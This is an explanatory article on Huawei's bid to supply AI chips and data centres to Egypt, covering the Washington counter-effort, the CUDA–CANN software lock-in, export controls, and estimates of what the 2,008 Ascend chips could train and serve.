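# Huawei's bid to supply AI chips to Egypt and the US–China contest over AI infrastructure in the Middle East and Africa

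## What does a country choose when it chooses AI chips?

Artificial-intelligence systems run on specialised chips that operators install by the thousand in data centres. Few companies design chips good enough for the largest systems, and nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese. A government that wants such computing at home usually has to import the chips from one of those two countries, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the best American ones. In August 2026 it became public that the Chinese company Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, while American officials tried to put together a rival offer, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Much of what a buyer commits to in such a contract is the software and services around the chips.

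### Chips, clusters and megawatts

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Using the model means repeatedly multiplying large tables of these numbers, called matrices. An ordinary central processor does this slowly because it is designed for many kinds of work. An AI chip, or accelerator, does many multiplications at once, and at low precision, since models still work with some rounding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the speed advantage at tens to thousands of times in an older background report, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close beside the processor. Without it, the chip's arithmetic units would be idle much of the time. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed for video games. Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend.

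Buyers use AI chips for two jobs, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the model's parameters until its predictions improve. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips working together for weeks. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question. It continues for as long as the service does, and it splits easily among small groups of chips that each serve different users. Compute is the amount of calculation that a set of chips can do or that a task needs. A country that starts from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run, can skip most of the training and buy compute mainly for inference.

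No single chip can train a large model, so engineers link many chips into a cluster, which Amazon defines in its glossary as chips and servers that function as one system. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so even fast chips sit idle when the links between them are slow.

The industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts of electrical power rather than number of chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one and the electricity supply often determines where anyone can build. One of Nvidia's standard racks, a cabinet just over two metres tall that holds 72 AI chips, draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in ordinary data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. A megawatt can power at most nine of the Nvidia racks, or about 650 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.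 The racks need liquid cooling because air cannot carry away that much heat, so an old government server room would not be suitable.

The Institute for Progress equates 100 megawatts with the consumption of roughly 75,000 homes. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI puts the cost of sites of that class at about $44 million per megawatt of server power, including some $30 million for computing hardware. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites estimates that Huawei's systems use two to four times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same output, so two centres with the same power supply can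 differ severalfold in how much computing they do.

### What comes with the chips

An AI chip in a data centre needs a host server with an ordinary processor, memory, storage and an operating system. Vendors therefore tend to sell complete racks, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for Congress. The racks need networking, and someone has to run the cluster as a cloud service, which means allocating chips to each agency, managing accounts and keeping users' data separate. The vendor, the government's own staff or a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) may do this. Maintenance goes on for years and requires spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the machine. The last layer is the applications, such as a translation tool or a system that recognises vehicles on camera, and these are the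 only part most officials will see.

Both sides prefer to sell all of this together. For the US government's export scheme, the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group of companies to cover hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications, even if a customer buys only some of them. Huawei published a reference design for building entire AI data centres in North Africa at a summit in Egypt in April 2026, according to Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026).

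A buyer can mix suppliers in some of these layers but has much less freedom in choosing the software directly above the chip. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has been available since 2007 and is free, but it works only on Nvidia chips. Few AI developers still write CUDA code by hand. They write in Python with a framework called PyTorch, which uses CUDA to turn their work into instructions for the chip. CUDA now has a huge stock of ready-made, finely tuned code and a large community that answers questions, and every new user adds to both. Bruegel describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle and connects it with Nvidia's chip margins of 70 to 80 per cent.

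Huawei's equivalent is CANN. It has the same broad structure of driver, runtime and libraries, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes, and Huawei's torch_npu adapter lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend. By many accounts, the experience of using CANN has been poor. In *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* (May 2025), McMahon collected complaints from Chinese engineers about bugs with no solution online, and noted that Huawei's developer forums were quiet compared with Nvidia's. Huawei has since announced that it would open CANN's source code to outside developers, which should help, but Bruegel still found reports of serious usability problems in June 2026.

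### Moving a ministry's model from CANN to CUDA

Suppose a ministry runs an assistant that answers citizens' questions about permits and benefits. The ministry adapted an open-weight model using its own documents and runs it on a cluster of Ascend chips. A few years later, the ministry wants to move to Nvidia chips.

Much of this is easy to move. The ministry can copy the file of weights, its documents and its test questions. Code in ordinary PyTorch needs little change, because the framework's developers designed its plug-in system so that users need not care which make of chip they are using. The ministry can also export the model to ONNX, an open file format that McMahon compares to a PDF for AI models, although some operations do not export cleanly. The ministry's website can stay as it is if it sends questions to the model through a standard interface.

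The ministry must redo the lower-level software work. To make models run faster, engineers write kernels, small programs that fit one operation to one type of chip. According to *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), engineers writing kernels for CANN explicitly control how data moves through the chip's memory and the order in which its units run, and each new family of models requires more of this tuning. None of it helps on an Nvidia chip. The ministry must also redo the monitoring and the settings that divide the model among chips, and its staff must learn a different system. It must buy hardware again too, because the Ascend chips and most of their networking cannot be reused.

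The best measurements of what it costs to switch software come from moves in the opposite direction, from CUDA to CANN, since most moves have gone that way. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes putting two demanding models on a machine with sixteen Ascend 910 chips. The serving software needed twelve patches. Several features that would have raised speed had to stay off because they crashed or threatened correct output, and an outside program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after faults. Some errors corrupted the model's output without causing a crash, and a ministry would discover such errors late. Both models eventually worked correctly. Yu concludes that engineering effort, more than the price of the hardware, dominates the total cost. However, he chose models that strain the least mature parts of the system,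 and a simpler model would presumably give less trouble.

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better numbers for training. It compares run times for the same small language-model job on eight Nvidia H100 chips and eight Ascend 910Cs. The Nvidia chips finished in 128 seconds, while the first working version on Ascend took 563, or 4.4 times as long. The 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H100's peak speed, so hardware alone would explain a gap of about 1.3 times. Software accounted for most of the rest. A mature compiler for Nvidia chips merges many small operations into fewer large ones, and without it the Nvidia run took 338 seconds. On four other jobs, the gap averaged 2.8 times at first and fell to 1.5 after an AI coding agent spent up to eight hours tuning each job.

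If an AI agent can do in a working day what used to require scarce specialists, as in that last result, then software locks a country in to its chip supplier less than it seemed to in 2025, whichever supplier it starts with. The evidence comes from small jobs on at most eight chips, and moving a national cluster would be harder. But the ministry in the example would probably have an easier time than Yu did, since it is moving to CUDA, which is better tested because PyTorch's developers try new features on it first. The new chips would cost the ministry more than moving its software, and the larger uncertainty would be whether Washington would let it have them.

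### The companies, the agencies and the rules

Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, is the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment and has been in Egypt for decades. US restrictions on chipmaking tools have limited how many AI chips it can produce. Nvidia, an American company, leads the market, with about half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two-thirds of the computing capacity by Bruegel's count. AMD is a smaller American competitor with its own software layer, ROCm. Nvidia and AMD design their chips and have other companies make them. Microsoft would more likely provide cloud services to a project like Egypt's, since it owns Azure, one of the largest hyperscale services.

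Two US departments are involved. The Commerce Department restricts exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, and promotes them through its International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad and runs the American AI Exports Program. (Since the autumn of 2026 official texts have often used "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI", and the programme has changed its name to match. Commerce chose 33 groups of companies for it in November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).) The State Department handles the diplomacy. It approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about Egypt, and that same month it started a wider programme to speed up AI-related trade with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). In Egypt, the Ministry of Communications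 and Information Technology is responsible for telecoms and digital government and leads the work on the national AI strategy. The strategy aims for AI to contribute 7.7 per cent of GDP by 2030 (Channel Insider, *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer*, 2026).

The Entity List is a US government list of foreign companies, institutes and people. Exporters need a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, to the extent that each entry specifies, and the usual policy is to presume refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The list does not ban all dealings with a company, and it restricts what others can send to Huawei without restricting what Huawei sells. Whether other US rules apply to a foreign government that uses Ascend chips is a separate question.

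An export licence permits a specific shipment to a specific buyer. The seller has to describe the item and quantity, name the end user and explain the intended use, and Commerce often consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before it decides, according to the National Law Review. AI chips for Egypt have needed American permission since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, extends the requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. For a buyer like Egypt, the Entity List and the licence requirement partly work against each other, because the first makes it harder for Huawei to produce what Egypt might order, while the second makes the American alternative slower and less certain.

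### What each government wants

The stated aims of the executive order behind the US exports programme are to extend American leadership in AI and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of trade promotion, hopes for a world in which AI infrastructure rests on "American technology, standards, and values". The policy has a commercial rationale as well as a strategic one. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the race would go to the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

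Chinese leaders describe their aim as self-reliance. When US controls cut Chinese companies off from the best American chips, Beijing responded by funding a domestic industry, with Huawei at the forefront (Fortune, 2025). Bruegel lists subsidies, cheap energy, preference in state purchasing and diplomacy against the export controls among the means. Foreign markets would serve the same aim by bringing in revenue and engineers who learn CANN and write for it. The lack of such engineers is the most obvious weakness of Huawei's software.

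The buyer simply wants enough computing at a price it can afford, without depending on one power for it. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) argues that many states have hedged between great powers for decades and see no obvious reason to stop now. It recommends that governments write openness and interoperability into their purchasing rules, so that they can change suppliers later. For the ministry's assistant, that means open-weight models, plain PyTorch code and a contractual right to take the data away. A government can go further and buy from both sides. This works tolerably well for inference, because separate clusters can serve separate users, but badly for training, because two half-sized clusters of different makes cannot readily share one large job and each needs its own engineers and spare parts.

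## What did Huawei offer Egypt, and how did Washington respond?

Huawei bid on an Egyptian government tender for AI computing. Nearly everything publicly known about the bid comes from one Bloomberg story, published on 26 August 2026, six days before China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on a state visit. Mackenzie Hawkins reported the story with help from Gao Yuan and Matt Day. According to The Next Web, her sources were documents she had reviewed and people familiar with the matter.

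Huawei made a bid to supply the chips, though people sometimes describe the episode as a trial of Chinese chips in Egypt. No one has reported that any of the chips reached Egypt, so there are no performance measurements or engineers' opinions from there. The numbers that follow are what Huawei said it would deliver.

### The chips and the timetable

Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips. Of these, 1,408 from the Ascend 950 series would form a training cloud. The other 600 would run two inference clusters and could be either 950 series chips or the older 910B.

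Huawei committed to supplying its newest generation for only about 70 per cent of the order, so saying that it offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend 950s overstates the bid. It is unclear why Huawei left open the choice between the 950 and the older 910B for the rest. Older chips are less of a handicap in inference, so a buyer might take the 910B to save money. The option would also help Huawei if it ran short of the newer chips. The published accounts don't make clear which side would choose.

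The Next Web identifies the newer chip as the 950DT, which ranks above the 910C, and says the whole order would roughly match the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. In Alhurra's *Xi Visits Cairo Amid a U.S.-China AI Contest*, Mohamed Azzam, a board member of the International Association for Management of Technology, called the project a first step that could support medium-sized government and business applications.

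Huawei proposed to finish the build in 12 months, but the accounts do not give a starting date. They also differ on the number of data centres. The Next Web refers to more than one, while Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026) describes one large centre. A training cloud and two inference clusters could sit in three places or in one hall, which would matter a good deal to a government that wanted to keep military work separate from a public service.

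### The presentation and iFlytek's part in it

Huawei's partner in the bid is iFlytek, a Chinese speech and surveillance company. Huawei would supply the chips and the systems around them, and iFlytek is involved in the applications. Both companies have been on the US Entity List since 2019, although Alhurra notes that the Commerce Department listed them for different reasons. The listing does not stop either company from selling to Egypt.

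Bloomberg's documents included a 102-page presentation. The two companies offered software to recognise vehicles and individuals and check them against a national population database. They also offered "situation awareness", a police and military term for a live picture of what is happening in an area, which they presented as a "one screen panoramic view of the city". This work is inference, so it would presumably run on the two smaller clusters, though the training cloud could be used to adapt the models to Egyptian streets and number plates.

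One slide, which gave examples of "basic video applications", carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. This is probably because vendors like to show work they have done for a large customer at home. The slide is fair evidence of the kind of system the companies had in mind, but it does little to show that the ministry has any part in the Egyptian project.

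According to both Alhurra and Business Today Egypt, Bloomberg described the intended uses as military, surveillance and other public services. The accounts give details only about surveillance. They do not name a branch of the armed forces or a military task, and "other public services" could cover anything from hospital records to a ministry's permit assistant. It is also unclear who proposed the surveillance functions. Egypt may have required them in its tender, or Huawei and iFlytek may have added them to make the offer more attractive. The 102-page presentation is a sales document, and a government can buy the computing capacity without taking all the applications.

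### Washington looks for a consortium

After the Trump administration learned of Huawei's pitch, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about making a counter-bid as a consortium. It is not publicly known how the administration learned of the pitch, or how long before 26 August. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Nvidia and AMD did not respond.

As far as anyone has reported, the department had only a list of companies to contact, and the choice of companies suggests its effort was at an early stage. A small project would hardly need chips from both Nvidia and AMD, so the department had probably not settled on the hardware. None of the three companies is an obvious counterpart to iFlytek, and a full bid would also need someone to construct the building and power it.

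The department's spokesperson said Egypt was "one of dozens of countries" with which the United States was discussing American leadership in AI, and that the United States was ready to work with other countries in ways that "respect sovereignty and expand capabilities". This confirms that American officials were talking to Egypt about AI. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not mention Huawei or the tender, and neither confirmed nor denied the approach to the three companies. The emphasis on sovereignty reads like an answer to a buyer worried about depending on a foreign supplier, but the department could have said the same about almost any country.

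The department also pointed to an export promotion programme for countries of the Global South, presumably the American AI Exports Program. The programme was then more than a year old and, by The Next Web's account, had produced no deals. The department would not say, when asked, whether any federal money was available for Egypt. Funding matters because American infrastructure companies had not historically treated Egypt as a market, and a company that has passed over a country for commercial reasons will want to know who is paying before it joins a bid there.

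The terms of an American offer were also unclear. Bloomberg could not establish what it would include or whether Washington would restrict how the technology was used. Washington could impose such restrictions through export licences, which can carry conditions and which Egypt, like about 40 other countries, needs for AI chips. If an American supplier matched everything in iFlytek's offer, Washington would be approving the same surveillance system under another brand. A supplier that refused to do so would be offering Egypt less than it may have asked for. Nobody has reported which option the department favoured.

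US officials could also threaten Egypt with penalties for using Huawei's chips. In May 2025 the US government warned that using Ascend chips could violate its export controls because they were designed and produced with American processes and equipment. It soon softened the wording and, according to Fortune, removed a reference to possible sanctions for using the chips "anywhere in the world". Under the milder version, which still stood in August 2026, using certain Huawei accelerators without American approval could bring a legal penalty. It is not known whether anyone has told Egypt this. If officials have, Egypt might choose partly to avoid penalties, and its choice would be weaker evidence of the chips' merits than if the bids competed only on price and quality.

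No American bid was publicly known when Xi arrived. On 27 August Channel Insider wrote that no competing bid had been confirmed, and just before the visit Alhurra reported that it was unclear whether the United States had submitted a formal proposal. Two weeks later, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026), published by the same outlet, said that Washington "responded with a rival offer" but gave no contents, date or bidder. Lee was writing after Egypt had announced a much larger data centre built on Nvidia technology, which may explain the phrase. Without more evidence, it is safer to say that the State Department tried to organise a rival offer.

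An American bid might also have come too late. Governments commonly reject offers that arrive after a tender's closing date, unless they extend the deadline or start again. Neither Egypt's closing date nor its planned decision date is public. If the tender had already closed when the State Department started calling companies, the department would have needed Egypt's cooperation to get any American bid considered. It might have preferred to propose a separate project outside the tender.

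### Two claims to be first

Bloomberg wrote that the project, if completed, could be the first known export of Ascend chips. Huawei had been trying to sell them abroad for more than a year. In 2025 it offered the 910B, in quantities in the low thousands, to possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but it had closed no deal when Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reported on the effort. Huawei was making too few of its better chip at the time, the 910C, to offer it abroad. The Egyptian bid is about the same size as those earlier offers, but Huawei was now willing to export its best chips.

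Bloomberg's word "known" allows for earlier exports that went unreported. Companies need not announce every sale, and a small shipment of processors could have escaped journalists' notice. Huawei also operates its own data centres abroad, including a cloud region that it launched in Cairo in 2024. If it had installed Ascend chips at such a site for its own use, outsiders might never have heard of the export. Business Today Egypt's phrase, "first major export deal", instead implies that there had been minor ones.

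Even a small first sale would matter, because it would show that a foreign government was willing to build on Huawei's hardware and that Huawei could spare the chips. According to The Next Web, small first shipments to markets that others had neglected helped Huawei gain its lead in telecoms equipment. Huawei may be hoping to do the same with AI chips, but the telecoms precedent is a weaker guide to whether it will succeed, because Huawei did not face the present limits on its chip production when it built that business.

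The other claim, which Bloomberg rightly hedged, is that the tender may be the first time the United States and China have competed directly for one government AI project. Brazil was already building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American, but buying one from each side did not make them bid for the same contract. Egypt would be different only if there were also an American bid. In late August, Huawei had made an offer, but there had been only some telephone calls to American companies, so direct competition was still a prospect.

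### How far to trust the reporting

Many articles on the story agree because they share a source, Bloomberg. The Next Web, Channel Insider, Alhurra and Business Today Egypt all relay its report, and MENA Startup Digest's *Huawei Bids to Supply Egypt With 2,008 AI Chips as US Weighs* credits another outlet that was itself passing the story on. These five articles add almost no evidence for the story beyond Bloomberg's report.

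They can also introduce mistakes. Business Today Egypt describes the 600 inference chips as a separate system "designed to control AI models as they are developed". This misstates the purpose of nearly a third of the order, and a reader might mistake the chips for a safety mechanism. The date of the bid may also be wrong. Al-Monitor's *Xi makes first Egypt visit in decade as Cairo gets caught in* (2026) says Huawei submitted it in August, but that is when Bloomberg's story appeared, and the other accounts do not give a submission date.

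The original report is fairly strong evidence of what the bid contained. Details such as the 1,408 chips, the 102 pages and the insignia on a particular slide suggest that the reporter had the documents, and they would be easy to deny if they were wrong. Huawei declined to comment, which doesn't confirm the bid, but if it had made no bid in Egypt it could simply have said so. A little independent support comes from an April summit where Huawei presented its data-centre design for North Africa. The summit was part of a congress that government officials attended, according to an Arab Finance report based on Huawei's press release, so Huawei was openly marketing this type of product in Egypt four months before the story broke.

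Bloomberg's readers cannot inspect the documents, and the number of chips or the mix of models in the bid may have changed since the leak.

The evidence for the American side is thinner. Documents about Huawei's proposal are unlikely to show what the State Department did after learning of it, so that part of the account presumably comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. They may have had their own reasons to talk. For example, an official might have wanted the story published a week before Xi's visit to push a reluctant company to join or a colleague to find money. That is speculation, and such a motive would not make the account false, but the reported approach to the three companies deserves somewhat less confidence than the figure of 1,408 chips.

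### What the governments have left unsaid

None of these accounts mentions a bidder besides Huawei or names the Egyptian body that issued the tender. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology is the most obvious candidate, given its role in the national AI strategy, but the military uses make a defence or security body possible too. Alhurra reported that Egypt had not disclosed the value of the offer by the time of Xi's visit. Azzam told the outlet that Huawei's processors are a less expensive alternative to Nvidia's and may be easier to obtain, but he was speaking of the chips in general. Without a price, it is unclear whether Huawei was offering Egypt a bargain, a subsidised showcase for its chips or an ordinary commercial deal.

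Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions, though it may have had little to tell because foreign ministries do not normally run computing tenders. MENA Startup Digest found no public comment from any Egyptian authority and no confirmation that Egypt had accepted Huawei's bid.

China's Foreign Ministry did not mention Huawei's bid at its press briefings on 26 and 27 August, and no reporter asked about it. On 26 August, its spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered a question about Xi's trip by speaking of "fruitful outcomes in cooperation across various fields" between China and Egypt (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 26, 2026*, 2026). That briefing may have taken place before the story about the bid appeared, but the next day's took place after it. Asked on 27 August about foreign equipment in the American power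 grid, Lin objected to stretching the idea of national security "to go after foreign enterprises" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026*, 2026). He would quite possibly have said something similar about Huawei in Egypt if a reporter had asked.

<!-- Note to editor: this section does not draw on the Al-Eqtisadiah syndication (S4). The researcher's note asks you to confirm its use, given the tool's notice about Bloomberg's text, and no confirmation was in the material. The facts come from the other pages instead. -->

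## How much computing would 2,008 Ascend chips provide?

At their rated speeds, the 2,008 Ascend chips would do about as much training work as 400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 100 to 235 of its newer Rubin chips. The computing power Egypt actually got would depend on how much of the rated speed engineers could reach, which is harder to predict for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's.

### Rated speeds

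Chipmakers rate AI chips in floating-point operations (single multiplications or additions) per second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion of these per second. The rating depends on the number format, because a chip works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits, though it loses some precision. Engineers commonly train models in 16-bit formats (BF16 or FP16) and increasingly use the shorter FP8 and FP4, especially for inference.

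Huawei makes the 950DT in several grades. Lockwood, who compiles figures from Huawei's technical documents, lists versions with 36, 32 or 28 active cores and either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Xu (2025) announced the chip in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* with figures that match the best of these, 1 petaflop at FP8 and 144 gigabytes. The systems on Huawei's product pages use slower chips. The liquid-cooled cabinet holds 64 chips with 96 gigabytes each, which together reach 58.8 petaflops at FP8, or 0.92 per chip. The air-cooled server holds eight chips, which reach only 0.80 petaflops each.

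No account of the Egyptian bid gives the grade, so the calculations below assume cabinets for the training cloud and servers for the inference clusters. This is a guess from the arithmetic. The training cloud's 1,408 chips would fill exactly 22 cabinets, while the inference clusters' 600 chips would fill exactly 75 servers but would not divide evenly into cabinets.

NVIDIA lists Rubin as available, and its predecessor, the B300, is also shipping. NVIDIA quotes some B300 speeds for "sparse" calculation, which doubles the rating by skipping zeros. The table halves those figures to make them comparable.

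| Per chip | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 910B | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, petaflops | 0.43–0.49 | 0.28–0.40 | 2.25 | 4 |
| FP8 speed, petaflops | 0.80–0.92 | unsupported | 4.5 | 17.5 |
| FP4 speed, petaflops | 1.56–1.78 | unsupported | 13.5 | 35 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 96 | 32 or 64 | about 260 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 0.8 or 1.6 | 8 | 19.2 |
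| Link to other chips, terabytes per second | up to 1.68 | 0.39 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Power, kilowatts | 1.6–1.8, with its share of the cabinet or server | 0.4, chip alone | not listed | 2.5, with its share of the whole site |

All of these figures are ratings, not measurements of chips running an AI model. The 910B's speeds and memory come from CSET, which read the technical documents for the chip's several versions. Its power and link speed come from EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an unofficial database, and are the least reliable numbers in the table. Nvidia's pages differ slightly on Rubin. The page on eight-chip systems lists 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and marks its figures as preliminary.

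Two of the ratings also make Huawei's chips look slightly better than they are. CSET found that about a quarter of the 910B's advertised gain over its predecessor came from Huawei starting to count a second type of computing unit towards peak performance. Nvidia's and Huawei's link speeds also measure different things. According to Epoch AI, all 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time, whereas Huawei's figure is the rate at which each chip can send data into a shared network that may be congested further along.

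### Testing the "few hundred" comparison

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, equated the order with a few hundred top Nvidia processors "under typical training parameters". At 16 bits, the 1,408 training chips are rated at 684 petaflops in total and the 600 inference chips at 255. The combined 939 petaflops equals about 417 Nvidia B300s at 2.25 petaflops each. The next table repeats this calculation for each format. In each cell, the first number assumes that all 2,008 chips are 950DTs. The second assumes that the 600 inference chips are a mid-range version of the 910B, rated at 0.313 petaflops in *AscSpMM* (2026). The 910B has to run FP8 and FP4 work at its 16-bit speed.

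| Basis of comparison | Equivalent B300s | Equivalent Rubins |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 415 / 390 | 235 / 220 |
| FP8 speed | 395 / 330 | 100 / 85 |
| FP4 speed | 255 / 200 | 100 / 75 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,005 / 825 | 420 / 345 |

So Bloomberg's comparison holds for the B300 in every format. It holds for Rubin only at 16 bits, and a buyer using FP8 or FP4 would need 75 to 100 Rubins to match the order. At FP8, the order provides as much computing as about 900 H100s, which Nvidia released in 2022.

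Huawei compares much better on memory bandwidth, which may be the fairer measure for a chatbot because a chip producing an answer spends most of its time fetching the model from memory. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, although the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar. The 950DT may since have fallen behind on bandwidth per dollar, as Huawei had raised its price by 60 per cent by September, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

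### What the chips achieve in practice

Every training run reaches only part of its chips' rated speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent, but many teams fall well short of that, even on Nvidia chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent for a model trained on B300s, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports 19 to 21 per cent for Turkish legal models trained on H100s at a public supercomputer in Spain. A government training a model in its own language would be in much the same position as the Mecellem team.

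Utilisation on Ascend is probably lower. In the small training jobs that Chen and colleagues timed, Huawei's 910C lost about half of its potential performance to software before tuning and an eighth after it. If the same held for the Egyptian order, its theoretical equivalent of 400 B300s would fall to between 185 and 350 in practice.

The most serious known failure happened at a much larger scale, when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI, which recounts the episode, considers CANN years behind CUDA. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese developers were still training largely on Nvidia chips, then running the finished models on domestic ones.

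Smaller tests suggest that inefficient code wastes some of the chips' speed. *AscendGYM* (2026) measured the gains from rewriting individual kernels on a 910C. At best, one ran 3.29 times as fast and another only 1.17 times, so the original code sometimes wasted most of the chip's capacity and sometimes very little. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that kernels written in the Ascend version of Triton, a programming language meant to spare engineers such chip-specific work, ran far slower than those in Huawei's own library. An Egyptian team could avoid much of this trouble by staying with standard models and Huawei's library, but not if it wanted to try a new design.

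Huawei's chips have done better at running finished models than at training them. Lockwood cites a report that the 910C reached 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance in DeepSeek's research. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak speed, so it lost only about a fifth of its expected performance to software. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, DeepSeek's V4 model ran on the 950DT on the day of its release in 2026. This shows that Huawei can prepare its newest chip for an important model in advance when the developer cooperates. It is weaker evidence about models whose developers don't work with Huawei.

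Most of these tests used the 910B or 910C. The 950DT may be easier to program, because Huawei added hardware support for the programming style CUDA is built on. Epoch AI notes that this support took up scarce chip area. But kernels tuned for the older chips will need work before they run well on the 950DT.

### A training run

The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the chips do two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. The estimate leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which was about 2 per cent of the total for the Beam model.

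A model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

The training cloud's 1,408 chips are together rated at 6.84 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits. At 20 per cent utilisation they would do 1.37 × 10¹⁷, and the run would take 30 days. It would take 15 days at 40 per cent utilisation and two months at 10 per cent. Training in FP8 could at best halve these times.

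The run might not go smoothly across the whole cloud. Huawei's product page lists the cabinets in groups of 64 or 1,024 chips, although Xu had announced groups of up to 8,192. If 1,024 is the limit for Egypt, the other 384 chips would be outside the fast network, and engineers might prefer to train on only 1,024, even though the run would take about 42 days.

### An assistant for citizens

For inference, the same 30-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter fills 30 gigabytes. If each of the 600 chips holds a full copy and handles 50 conversations at once, and each conversation needs another gigabyte of working memory, a chip must read 80 gigabytes to produce the next token for all 50 users. This would take 20 milliseconds at the chip's full bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, or 40 milliseconds at a more realistic half of that. At the slower speed, each user would receive 25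 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, and the two clusters could answer 30,000 people at once. Many more could have the service open, since users spend most of their time reading and typing.

This estimate leaves out the processing of long questions and documents, but it is not wildly optimistic. It works out to 1,250 tokens per second per chip, about half the roughly 2,400 implied by Xu's projection for 8,192 chips using FP4.

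With 910Bs, the service would be noticeably worse. A 64-gigabyte chip can hold the model and perhaps 20 conversations, and its slower memory would give each user 16 tokens per second, so the clusters could answer about 12,000 people at once. Any camera recognition of the kind iFlytek proposed would compete for the same chips.

### Power and scale

Huawei lists a power draw of about 100 kilowatts per cabinet and a maximum of 14.5 kilowatts per server, so the 22 cabinets would draw 2.2 megawatts and the 75 servers up to 1.1 megawatts. The servers would draw less if Egypt took 910Bs for inference. Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* gives a maximum of 5.6 kilowatts for a server with eight of the earlier Ascend 910 chips. Using that figure as a rough guide, 75 servers would draw 0.4 megawatts. Cooling, storage and networking might add 30 per cent, bringing the whole order to between 3.4 and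 4.3 megawatts, about as much as 3,000 homes use.

Nvidia's chips do far more computing with the same electricity. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubins, which works out at five times as many 16-bit operations per watt as Huawei's cabinet and twelve times as many at FP8. These figures are based on ratings, but the gap is wider than the two to four times that Bruegel cited for Huawei's systems in general. Egypt could probably accept the extra power use at 4 megawatts, but the electricity would be a serious cost on a site a hundred times larger.

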